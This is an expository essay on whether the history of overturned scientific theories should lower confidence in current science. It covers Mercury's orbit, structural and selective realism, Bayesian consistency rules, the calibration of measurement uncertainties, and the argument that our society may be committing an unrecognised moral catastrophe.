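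*The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes about 5,026 arcseconds of the advance to a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which changes the direction astronomers measure from. The pull of the other planets, calculated from Newton's law, accounts for about 531 more, including 278 from Venus, 154 from Jupiter and 90 from the Earth. These two causes leave roughly 43 arcseconds unaccounted for.

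The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced an unexplained remainder in Mercury's motion in 1859, according to *Was Einstein Right?* (2014). He had already explained oddities in the motion of Uranus by predicting a new planet, Neptune, which an observer in Berlin found within one degree of the predicted place. Astronomers therefore looked for another planet near Mercury, which they named Vulcan, but they never found it. Asaph Hall instead tried changing Newton's law so that gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. This fitted Mercury's motion but gave wrong results for other planets.

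Einstein tried twice to account for the part of Mercury's perihelion motion that Newton's theory left unexplained. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reconstructs both attempts from his papers. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used a draft of general relativity and got only 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein kept quiet about this result and went on working on the draft. In November 1915 his new theory gave 43, when astronomers put the unexplained motion at 45, give or take 5.

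In general relativity, Mercury's perihelion advances on each orbit by the following fraction of a full circle:

3GM ÷ (c²p).

For the Sun, GM ÷ c² is 1.48 kilometres, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and c the speed of light. The length p, which describes the size and shape of the orbit, is 55.5 million kilometres for Mercury. Three times the first length, divided by p, is 4.43 ÷ 55,500,000, or about 8 parts in 100 million. The perihelion advances by this fraction of a full circle each orbit. A full circle has 1,296,000 arcseconds, so the advance is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or about 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

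Further from the Sun, p is larger and the fraction is smaller, so the two theories agree more closely. Physicists call Newton's law a limit of general relativity because Einstein's equations give almost the same motions as Newton's where gravity is weak and speeds are low.

General relativity changed Newton's picture of the world far more than it changed his predictions. Newton believed in an absolute space and an absolute time that are the same for everyone, whatever matter is present. Under his law, every body pulls on every other instantly, at any distance. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, planets follow the curvature, and changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. But the other planets still account for 531 arcseconds per century of the precession of Mercury's orbit, and Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's position still holds.

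### Fresnel's equation and the phlogiston chemists

Early in the nineteenth century the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a wave in an elastic ether. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, he found that

R ÷ I = tan(i − r) ÷ tan(i + r).

I and R are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves. The light arrives at angle i and continues inside the glass at angle r, both measured from the perpendicular. Light that reaches ordinary glass at 45° continues at about 28°, so the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 3.30, or 0.09. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects a little under 1 per cent of this light.

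Physicists later derived Fresnel's equation from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields. They eventually gave up the ether but didn't have to change the equation.

Chemists who gave up phlogiston had much less to keep. The theory had no comparable equations, and its central claim was backwards, since burning materials take up oxygen rather than give something off. Burning 24 grams of magnesium produces about 40 grams of ash. But phlogiston chemists correctly saw that burning and rusting are the same sort of change, and that heating an ore with charcoal can reverse it. Their successors kept that classification but explained the changes as the gain and loss of oxygen.

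### Which parts deserve belief

In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré used Fresnel's case to answer people who spoke of the bankruptcy of science. He argued that equations express real relations between things, while words such as "ether" are only images of objects that "nature will eternally hide from us". The philosopher John Worrall revived this idea in 1989 as structural realism, the view that we should believe in the mathematical structure of a successful theory but not in its account of what things are. Worrall admitted that it was unusual for an equation to survive unchanged, as Fresnel's did. More often, as with Newton, the old equations reappear only as limiting cases of the new ones.

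Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos proposed keeping whatever parts of a theory produced its successes, a view now known as selective realism. Kitcher separated the posits used in a theory's explanations from those that only have to exist for the theory to be literally true. Fresnel's ether is a natural example of the second kind. Under Psillos's test, a hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction if scientists could not derive the prediction without it and no other reasonable hypothesis could replace it.

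The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Timothy Lyons's objection that the lack of a substitute has no bearing on whether a hypothesis actually contributed. Peter Vickers then suggested a simpler rule, that if a hypothesis contributes only because it implies a weaker claim, we need believe only the weaker claim. Vickers worried that one could keep weakening a claim until only its mathematics was left, which would turn selective realism into structural realism.

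Norton objects to both views in *Small-r realism*. One of Psillos's main examples is Sadi Carnot, who in 1824 founded the theory of heat engines while believing that heat was a substance, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. Psillos says Carnot's results did not depend on that belief. Norton replies that they did, because Carnot's whole analysis starts from the idea that an engine passes heat from a hot body to a cold one, and he pictured engines that way because he thought heat could not be used up. If Norton is right, a false assumption was essential to one of physics' great successes.

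Supporters of structural realism don't agree on what structure is. If the view is only that the world's contents stand in relations of a certain form, it is nearly empty, as Max Newman pointed out in 1928, because such relations exist among almost any large enough collection of things. Norton adds that structural realists have to ignore good evidence. When J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, his experiments supported the claim that it is a charged particle as well as the equations he used to describe it. Ian Hacking defended the opposite of structural realism, arguing that we should believe in electrons because experimenters use them as tools, but stay neutral about theories of them.

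Norton prefers to judge case by case, but he doesn't deny that structures survive. He and Jonathan Bain found that the mathematical expression for the electron's energy stayed stable through relativity and quantum theory. But they found this in hindsight, and Thomson could not have known in 1897 which part of his theory would last.

### Picking the survivors in hindsight

Kyle Stanford, who also proposed the argument from unconceived alternatives, thinks hindsight undermines selective realism altogether, because realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful. The two judgments are almost bound to agree, so their agreement doesn't support selective realism.

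Psillos replies that we can find the sources of a theory's success without knowing what replaced it. Before he had a working theory of his own, Einstein knew that Newton's law of attraction yielded the 531 arcseconds, so he required any new theory to recover the law as a limit.

A physicist in 1850 could have sorted some of Newton's claims in the way Psillos describes. As Newton knew, the planets move round the Sun in the same way whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or drifting steadily through it. The physicist could therefore have seen that absolute rest contributed nothing to Newton's predictions. But the same physicist would have concluded that instant gravitational attraction and a single time for everyone did contribute, because the calculations used both. These assumptions turned out to be false, though close enough to the truth in the solar system to give good results.

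Psillos can still say that replaced theories were approximately true. Norton finds this phrase too vague to help. The Washington Monument is about 555 feet tall, so the meaning is clear if someone says it is approximately 560 feet tall. But if they say it is approximately true that the monument is a column on the Mall 560 feet tall, the mistake could be in the height, the shape or the place. A Newtonian in 1850 who called Newton's theory approximately true would have been right, but could not have said where it would fail. Physicists could say precisely where after 1915, but by then they no longer needed to forecast the failure.

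### Rules for picking claims that will last

Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, proposes a test for which scientific claims will last. At least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging and to call it an established scientific fact. Their community must also be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. Vickers says no claim meeting both conditions has ever been overturned. Claims that meet both include that the Sun is a star, that smoking causes cancer and that continents drift.

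In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) recommends that people who can't assess the direct evidence for a claim ignore it and look only at what the scientific community thinks of the claim. His best support comes from cases in which scientists agreed on something before they could observe it. For instance, chemists agreed that benzene molecules are hexagonal rings, and microscopes eventually showed the rings.

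Newton's law of gravity is a hard case for Vickers. In 1890 nearly every physicist would have called it an established fact. Vickers could answer that physicists were then too few and too alike to meet his second condition. That may be true, but the condition would then also exclude most other claims made before the twentieth century. A record with no failures is less impressive if most of the claims in it have had little time to fail.

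Norton shares Vickers's confidence in most established science. But Vickers compares the certainty of its claims to our certainty that the Second World War happened, and Norton thinks this underestimates the chance of error. Norton also objects that agreement among scientists is only a strong sign that good evidence exists and doesn't itself establish anything.

The philosopher Carl Hoefer uses a different standard. In *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, he and Martí defend belief in the parts of science that we cannot coherently imagine to be false without resorting to radical scepticism, such as the idea that we are brains in vats. Hoefer includes the basic properties of atoms, the ways they combine, and our knowledge of electronics. He leaves out quantum theory, despite its enormous success.

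French and Saatsi, in *Scientific Realism and the Quantum*, give Hoefer's two reasons for excluding quantum theory from the science he trusts. Physicists can't agree on what the theory implies about the world, since versions with many parallel worlds and versions with hidden particle paths fit the same experiments. Physicists also expect to replace it with a theory that includes gravity. Saatsi questions the exclusion because engineers now control spin, a purely quantum property of particles, in new kinds of electronic device. Hoefer trusts ordinary electronics because of its success, and the same reason would seem to apply here.

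Norton agrees with Hoefer about quantum theory but does not think we can rule something out because we are unable to imagine it. Nineteenth-century physicists could not have imagined quantum theory, which overturned things they were certain of. Hoefer's standard works better for specific claims than for whole theories. Water, for example, will still consist of hydrogen and oxygen even if physicists replace quantum theory.

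### What can't be done

Some people think we should doubt present claims of impossibility because past ones were overturned. In 1823 Jean-Louis Prévost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas predicted that the colouring matter of blood could not be isolated, because they had failed to isolate it themselves. In 1835 Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of, because he assumed that chemists would need a sample. But in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element produces its own pattern of lines in light. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of useful power from atoms as "moonshine", because experimenters were putting in far more energy than they got out. Physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor nine years later.

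In each case someone knew of no method and concluded that there wasn't one. People are bad at imagining methods that nobody has invented, so we should distrust such forecasts. But no law of nature ruled out isolating haemoglobin or analysing starlight, and scientists didn't have to give up any well-tested law to do either.

A perpetual-motion machine would violate the conservation of energy if it gave out more energy than it took in, and the second law of thermodynamics if it ran by turning the warmth of its surroundings entirely into work. An engine that takes heat from a boiler at 500 kelvin and releases it into surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300 ÷ 500, or 40 per cent, of that heat into work. Carnot used the caloric theory of heat to argue that there must be a maximum of this kind, and physicists kept the limit when they abandoned the theory.

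Norton notes that the evidence for the conservation of energy is far stronger than the evidence for any report of a perpetual-motion machine. Suppose you think a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of working. A demonstration would always convince you if the machine worked, and would fool you one time in a thousand if it didn't. After a convincing demonstration, the chance that the machine works is still about one in a million.

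Faster-than-light signalling conflicts with special relativity in a way that a better engine could not fix. In that theory, an observer moving at speed v assigns an event the time

t′ = (t − vx ÷ c²) ÷ √(1 − v² ÷ c²),

where t and x are the event's time and distance for someone at rest. Suppose you send a message at time zero and it arrives 10 light years away after one year. For an observer travelling in the same direction at half the speed of light, it arrives at time (1 − 5) ÷ 0.866, or 4.6 years before you sent it. If that observer received it and replied at ten times the speed of light by their own measurements, the reply would reach you about 3.2 years before you sent the message. To avoid this, physicists would have to give up the principle that the laws of nature are the same for both of you.

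In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos had covered 730 kilometres about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. Most physicists suspected a mistake, and the team later traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable.

We can learn little about such prohibitions from the failures of Prévost, Dumas, Comte and Rutherford, because none of them derived his forecast from a well-tested law. A better comparison is the rule that nobody can turn one element into another. Chemists had excellent evidence for it by 1900, yet Rutherford and Frederick Soddy soon found that radioactive thorium turns into other elements by itself. But chemists had tested the rule only in chemical reactions, where it still holds.

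Mercury's orbit illustrates why exceptions tend to appear where nobody has tested. A new theory has to agree with the measurements that supported the old one, so it can differ only by amounts too small for anyone to have noticed or in conditions nobody has examined. Conservation of energy may already have an exception, since light loses energy as the universe expands and general relativity has no generally accepted way to add up the energy of the whole universe. This doesn't help an inventor whose machine would have to violate conservation of energy in a workshop, where physicists and engineers have tested it most thoroughly.

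## What past errors allow us to expect about present conclusions

Taken literally, trusting a current theory is inconsistent with expecting future evidence to overturn it, although someone who knows how often scientists have been wrong may want to do both. The inconsistency can be proved in two lines.

### The average of your future credences

Let H be a hypothesis and E a finding that may or may not turn up. H can be true with E or without it, so

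P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

The second line is an average of the two credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is. Your present credence must equal that average. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the result its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians know it as a case of the law of total expectation.

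Suppose your credence in a theory is 0.9, and you think there is an 8 per cent chance of a finding that would lower it to 0.1. If x is your credence when the finding doesn't turn up, then

0.9 = 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.92 × x,

and x is about 0.97. A probable small gain balances an improbable large loss.

The same equation limits how likely you can think the loss is. Even if not getting the finding would make you certain of the theory, the chance that your credence will fall from 0.9 to 0.1 can't be more than one in nine. Anyone who shares William Newton-Smith's expectation that every theory will be found false within about 200 years should already give every current theory a low credence.

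Your credence can still move a long way. Before you look at a tossed coin, your credence in heads is 0.5, and you know that it will soon be 0 or 1. But you can't expect it to rise or fall on average. A friend who has already seen the coin can predict which way your credence will move, because the theorem applies only to your expectations about your own credences.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers treated an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. An evil life can be evidence of guilt only if a good life is evidence of innocence. Suppose an accuser's credence in her guilt was 0.2 before anyone asked how she had lived. If either answer would raise it to 0.3, it should have been 0.3 already.

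### Trusting your later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called Reflection, which requires a similar consistency over time. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, explains it as treating your future self as an expert. Supposing that your credence in a claim will be 0.7 next year, your credence in it now should be 0.7. If you are unsure what you will think next year, your credence now should be the average of the possibilities.

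Van Fraassen defended the rule with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to you but together guarantee a loss. Suppose you think there is a 40 per cent chance that your credence in some theory will be 0.5 next year, and that even if this happens, the theory is 70 per cent likely to be true. You should then be willing to pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the theory is true, with a refund if your credence doesn't become 0.5. If it does become 0.5, you will be willing to sell the ticket for $50, a loss of $20. A bookmaker now offers you a side bet in which you win $12 if your credence becomes 0.5 and lose $8 if it doesn't. This bet is fair at your odds, but together the bets lose you $8 whatever happens.

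*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports that, despite this argument, most philosophers consider the rule implausible because it has so many counterexamples. In one that Briggs takes from David Christensen, you are about to swallow a drug that will make you 99 per cent sure you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection requires you to be 99 per cent sure now. Other critics used the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him lose his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them and extended the rule to opinions too vague to express as exact numbers.

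Briggs's solution is to require Reflection only of people who are certain that their future evidence will be true and that they will respond to it correctly. Everyone else should subtract the error they expect from their future credence. Suppose your friend Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed and will leave you certain of it. You now think there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows the result and a 10 per cent chance that he is guessing. Half his guesses are correct, so when he says heads, he is right 95 per cent of the time. So your credence in heads now, supposing that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95 instead of 1.

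Another of Briggs's examples resembles the argument from past theories. You work at a small-town university and think you have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. But you know that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if you expect the later evidence against your hypothesis to be true and not misleading, you should lower your credence today rather than wait for it to arrive.

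For instance, if you think your credence has an 80 per cent chance of falling to 0.01 and a 20 per cent chance of rising to 0.9, it should now be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.19. The record of other people's discoveries is evidence about yours, but once you have taken it into account, you have no reason to expect your credence to fall further on average.

### Some beliefs, this belief and a named rival

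People who cite past errors may expect that some of our present beliefs will be overturned, that a particular belief will be overturned, or that a particular rival will replace it. These expectations need very different amounts of evidence.

If you hold 100 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.95, you should expect about five of them to be false. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. So you can be more than 99 per cent sure that you are wrong about something, while each claim remains 95 per cent likely to be true. If you gave up all 100 to avoid the five errors, you would lose about 95 truths. Philosophers discuss a similar case as the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes.

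The figure of 0.6 per cent holds only if the claims are independent. If all 100 rest on one method with a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and are all correct if the method is sound and all wrong otherwise, the expected number of errors is still five. But there is now a 95 per cent chance of no errors and a 5 per cent chance of 100. A good record over many related claims may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

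In *The Pessimistic Meta-Induction from the History of Science*, published by Edge, the journalist Kathryn Schulz writes that so many old theories have turned out wrong that we must assume most of today's will too. She extends the idea to law, religion, medicine and child-rearing. If most of today's theories will turn out wrong, our average credence in them should be below one half. She also draws the much weaker conclusion that all our theories are provisional and might be wrong, which is true even of claims we hold with 0.95 credence.

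Schulz also says that better ideas are almost certainly on the way. Even if they are, we don't know which ideas they will be. Suppose you give a theory a credence of 0.9, its best-known rival 0.03, and everything else 0.07. You then lower the theory to 0.8 because of past scientific errors. Unless that history favours one alternative over another, you should share the extra 0.1 among them in proportion to their earlier credences. This doubles the rival's credence, but only to 0.06.

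Mercury's orbit is a real example. An astronomer in the 1890s could have correctly expected Newton's law of gravity to fail, yet wrongly expected Asaph Hall's slightly altered version to replace it.

### How often measurements miss

Scientists seldom put a number on their confidence in a theory, but they do state the uncertainty of their measurements, and later researchers can check how often they understated it. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, found that 7 per cent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside intervals that should have excluded only 2 per cent. In seven other sets of estimates, the share that fell outside ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

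Physicists sometimes find out why a measurement was off by more than its stated uncertainty. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil. His result was off by 0.6 per cent, three times its stated uncertainty, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Other discrepancies remain unexplained. Six measurements made before 1973 of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements consistently differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

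*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how physicists agreed on a wrong value for the speed of light. In 1935 a team using a rotating mirror published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second, give or take 6. Other physicists with different equipment got almost the same answer, and in 1942 Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, give or take 4. The true value is about 16 higher than Birge's, or four times his stated uncertainty. During the Second World War, engineers who guided aircraft by radar noticed that Birge's figure gave them wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was using radar for surveying, found the same problem and calculated a value of 299,792.4 in 1949.

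Birge later suggested why independent experiments had agreed so closely. A new instrument at first gives results far from the accepted value, so the experimenter looks for the causes and corrects them until the result is close to what everyone expects. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. But his own analysis of the 1935 experiment had also made its uncertainty look smaller by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. With all the observations included, the uncertainty is about 13 instead of 6, and today's value is not very surprising.

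Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did a much larger check, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. For example, 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 have a combined uncertainty of √(3² + 4²), or 5, so they differ by four times their combined uncertainty. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed the usual bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty.

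| Type of measurement | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 apart | Uncertainties needed to include 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

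These figures measure disagreement between experiments, not distance from the truth. If two results differ by five uncertainties, at least one is probably wrong, but we can't tell which from the difference alone. If several laboratories make the same mistake, as the physicists did with the speed of light, their results will agree. Bailey found signs of this in physics, where measurements published around the same time agree better than those published years apart.

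Large disagreements are also more common in some fields than in others. The set of physical constants contains only seven quantities, and large disagreements are less common when Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, is excluded. When Bailey looked only at six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass, the results came close to a bell curve. The same laboratories did much worse at chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

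If an interval must span 3.7 uncertainties instead of 1.96 on each side to include 95 per cent of differences, we should make our intervals nearly twice as wide. But the widening is equal in both directions. A physicist in 1942 who knew how often such measurements missed should have trusted Birge's ± 4 less, but could not have told from that record whether light was faster or slower than Birge thought.

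Isaac agrees with the international guidelines on measurement, which tell experimenters not to add arbitrary amounts for errors nobody has thought of. Scientists need to see which errors an experimenter considered and how much each contributes, and vague additions would hide this. But people who use the result need to know how often such results are wrong, and they can still widen the interval themselves.

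### Less extreme credences

The same correction applies to beliefs that aren't measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* suggests treating our beliefs like a thermometer's readings, which we trust only as far as we think the thermometer is reliable. A witness may be sure that the third man in a line-up is the murderer, and then learn that confident eyewitnesses are often wrong, especially under stress. This gives the witness a reason to be less sure, even though it has nothing to do with the third man.

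One proposal is to set your credence to the rate at which people in your situation are right, but this ignores how good your evidence is. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same facts, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both learn that people in their situation are right only 60 per cent of the time. Under the proposal, each should have a credence of 0.6 in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning makes no difference. Someone who sets their credence in every current theory to the success rate of past theories makes the same mistake, because some theories have far better evidence than others.

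A better method is to ask how likely it is that your reasoning contains a flaw you haven't noticed. Suppose your evidence makes a claim 99 per cent likely if you have assessed it correctly, but one such assessment in ten turns out to be worthless. If the claim would have a credence of 0.5 without the assessment, your overall credence should be

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.94.

If there is a one-in-ten chance of this kind of flaw, your credence should be at most 95 per cent, however strong the evidence appears. The same chance also raises very low credences, so a claim you assess as 1 per cent likely should have a credence of about 6 per cent.

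But 0.5 isn't always the right credence to fall back on. If your objection to a perpetual-motion machine turned out to contain a mistake, you would return to the tiny credence you had in the machine before you thought of the objection, not to 0.5.

In *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests a simple rule for estimating how often to expect surprises. If K of the N pieces of data collected so far were big surprises, counting the first, the chance that the next will be one is roughly K ÷ N. Three surprises in 60 results would give 5 per cent. The rule assumes that surprises don't come in groups, and Sandberg admits that we can't be sure of this. It also doesn't predict what the surprise will be.

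### Theories nobody has thought of

Bayes's theorem, as textbooks usually present it, requires a list of hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1. If the true theory isn't on the list, no amount of evidence can lead you to it. Kyle Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives suggests that the true theory is often missing. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true.

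Suppose your credence is 0.5 in theory A, 0.3 in theory B and 0.2 in the catch-all. You then make an observation that was 80 per cent likely if A is true and 20 per cent likely if B is. Multiplying each theory's credence by the likelihood of the observation gives 0.40 for A and 0.06 for B, so A is now nearly seven times as likely as B. You don't need the catch-all for this comparison.

You do need the probability of the observation on the catch-all to find out how likely A is overall, but nobody can work out how probable an observation is on a theory nobody has stated. If the figure is 10 per cent, the catch-all's product is 0.02 and the credence in A rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.48, or 0.83. If it is 90 per cent, the product is 0.18 and the credence in A is 0.40 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.63. So even when scientists can say precisely how much better one theory is than another, they may have only a rough idea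 of how likely the better one is to be true.

In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all a range of probabilities instead of a single made-up number. When someone thinks of a new theory, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the older theories stay the same. In the original example, before the observation, a new theory C might take 0.05 of the catch-all's 0.2, leaving 0.15 for theories still to come, while A and B would keep 0.5 and 0.3. Scientists can then check C against evidence they already have, as Einstein checked general relativity against the known motion of Mercury.

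The probability assigned to the catch-all, which covers theories nobody has thought of, doesn't support any particular theory. Once someone proposes a theory, it leaves the catch-all and needs enough evidence of its own to justify a larger share of the probability. This applies even more strongly to theories that scientists have examined and rejected. For instance, cosmologists can't give the steady-state theory any of the credence they reserve for unknown theories, because it was proposed in 1948 and failed its tests.

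### "They laughed at Galileo"

Galileo is a poor historical example of scientists rejecting a correct idea, though people whose own ideas scientists reject often cite him. Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed his main telescopic discoveries in 1611, and it was the Inquisition that convicted him in 1633, for defending Copernicus's theory. Alfred Wegener is a better example, because for decades most geologists rejected his proposal that continents drift.

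Whether ridicule is evidence for an idea depends on whether people ridicule correct ideas more often than incorrect ones. Suppose that one unorthodox idea in 1,000 is correct, and that scientists ridicule all the correct ones and 90 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 such ideas, they ridicule one that is correct and about 899 that are not. Ridicule therefore raises an idea's chance of being correct from one in 1,000 to about one in 900. The increase can't be larger if scientists ridicule 90 per cent of incorrect ideas, because they already ridicule every correct one. If they ridiculed only half of the correct ideas, a ridiculed idea would have about one chance in 1,800 of being correct, so ridicule would be evidence against it.

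Conservation of expected evidence implies that anyone who treats rejection as support for an idea must treat acceptance as evidence against it. But few people who compare themselves with Galileo would doubt their work more if a leading journal published it. If they would take either acceptance or rejection as proof that they were right, they are reasoning like the accusers in the witch trials Spee described.

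The history of wrongly rejected ideas supports expecting that scientists are now rejecting some correct ones. They therefore have good reason to explain their objections and to run an inexpensive test when one is available. But this history doesn't identify which rejected ideas are correct. As Carl Sagan pointed out, the fact that people laughed at some geniuses doesn't imply that everyone they laugh at is a genius. The famous examples are also a biased sample, because people rarely remember the rejected ideas that stayed rejected.

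*Small-r realism* quotes an exchange in which someone pressed the physicist Richard Feynman to prove that flying saucers were impossible. Feynman said he couldn't, but that they were very unlikely. The other person called this unscientific, but Feynman thought science could only establish "what is more likely and what less likely". Past mistakes may be a reason to call an idea very unlikely instead of impossible, but not a reason to believe it.

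### Past moral errors

The philosopher Evan Williams applied a similar induction to ethics in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Most societies have done something terrible on a large scale, such as keeping slaves or denying women basic rights, without realising it was wrong. Williams concludes that our own society is probably also guilty of some serious wrong that we don't recognise.

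1. Most other societies, past and present, have unknowingly committed serious wrongs on a large scale.
2. Our society resembles them in the respects that matter.
3. Therefore our society is probably committing such a wrong too.

The conclusion is only that there is at least one such wrong, so it needs much less historical evidence than the Galileo defence does. A society can get most of its many practices right and still be guilty of a catastrophe. Williams adds a second argument that doesn't depend on history. We could be badly wrong in many ways, for instance about how we treat animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. If there are 20 independent possibilities and each has a 5 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The chance could be much lower if the possibilities depend on one another, falling to 5 per cent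 if either all of them are real or none is.

The second premise of the historical argument is the easiest to dispute. Some societies have abolished slavery, extended the vote and learned to question their own customs, so their members might claim to be better at noticing wrongs than their ancestors. But people in earlier societies could also point to cruel practices they had given up, and people have a motive to think well of their own society. Progress on past wrongs is some evidence that fewer remain, though it would have to be very thorough to leave none.

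The evidence for past moral errors also raises a problem. Astronomers can use measurements to show that an old theory was false, but we can show that an earlier society acted wrongly only by relying on our own moral judgement, which Williams asks us to doubt. This doesn't defeat the argument. If we are right about slavery, earlier societies did make a serious moral mistake, and if we are wrong about something so important, our moral judgement is even less reliable than Williams supposes. People who think there are no moral truths will reject the premise for a different reason, since they think no society has made a moral mistake.

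We can't tell from Williams's argument what our catastrophe is. One person may suspect it is abortion, and another the laws against abortion. Both can cite the same history of blindness to other people's suffering, so they have to argue about abortion itself to settle which of them is right.

Williams recommends steps that would help no matter which wrong we are committing. He thinks society should treat moral and intellectual inquiry as an urgent priority, so that we discover our mistakes sooner. He also recommends saving resources and keeping our institutions flexible, because if we discover we have been doing something terrible, we will need to stop quickly, and stopping may be expensive.
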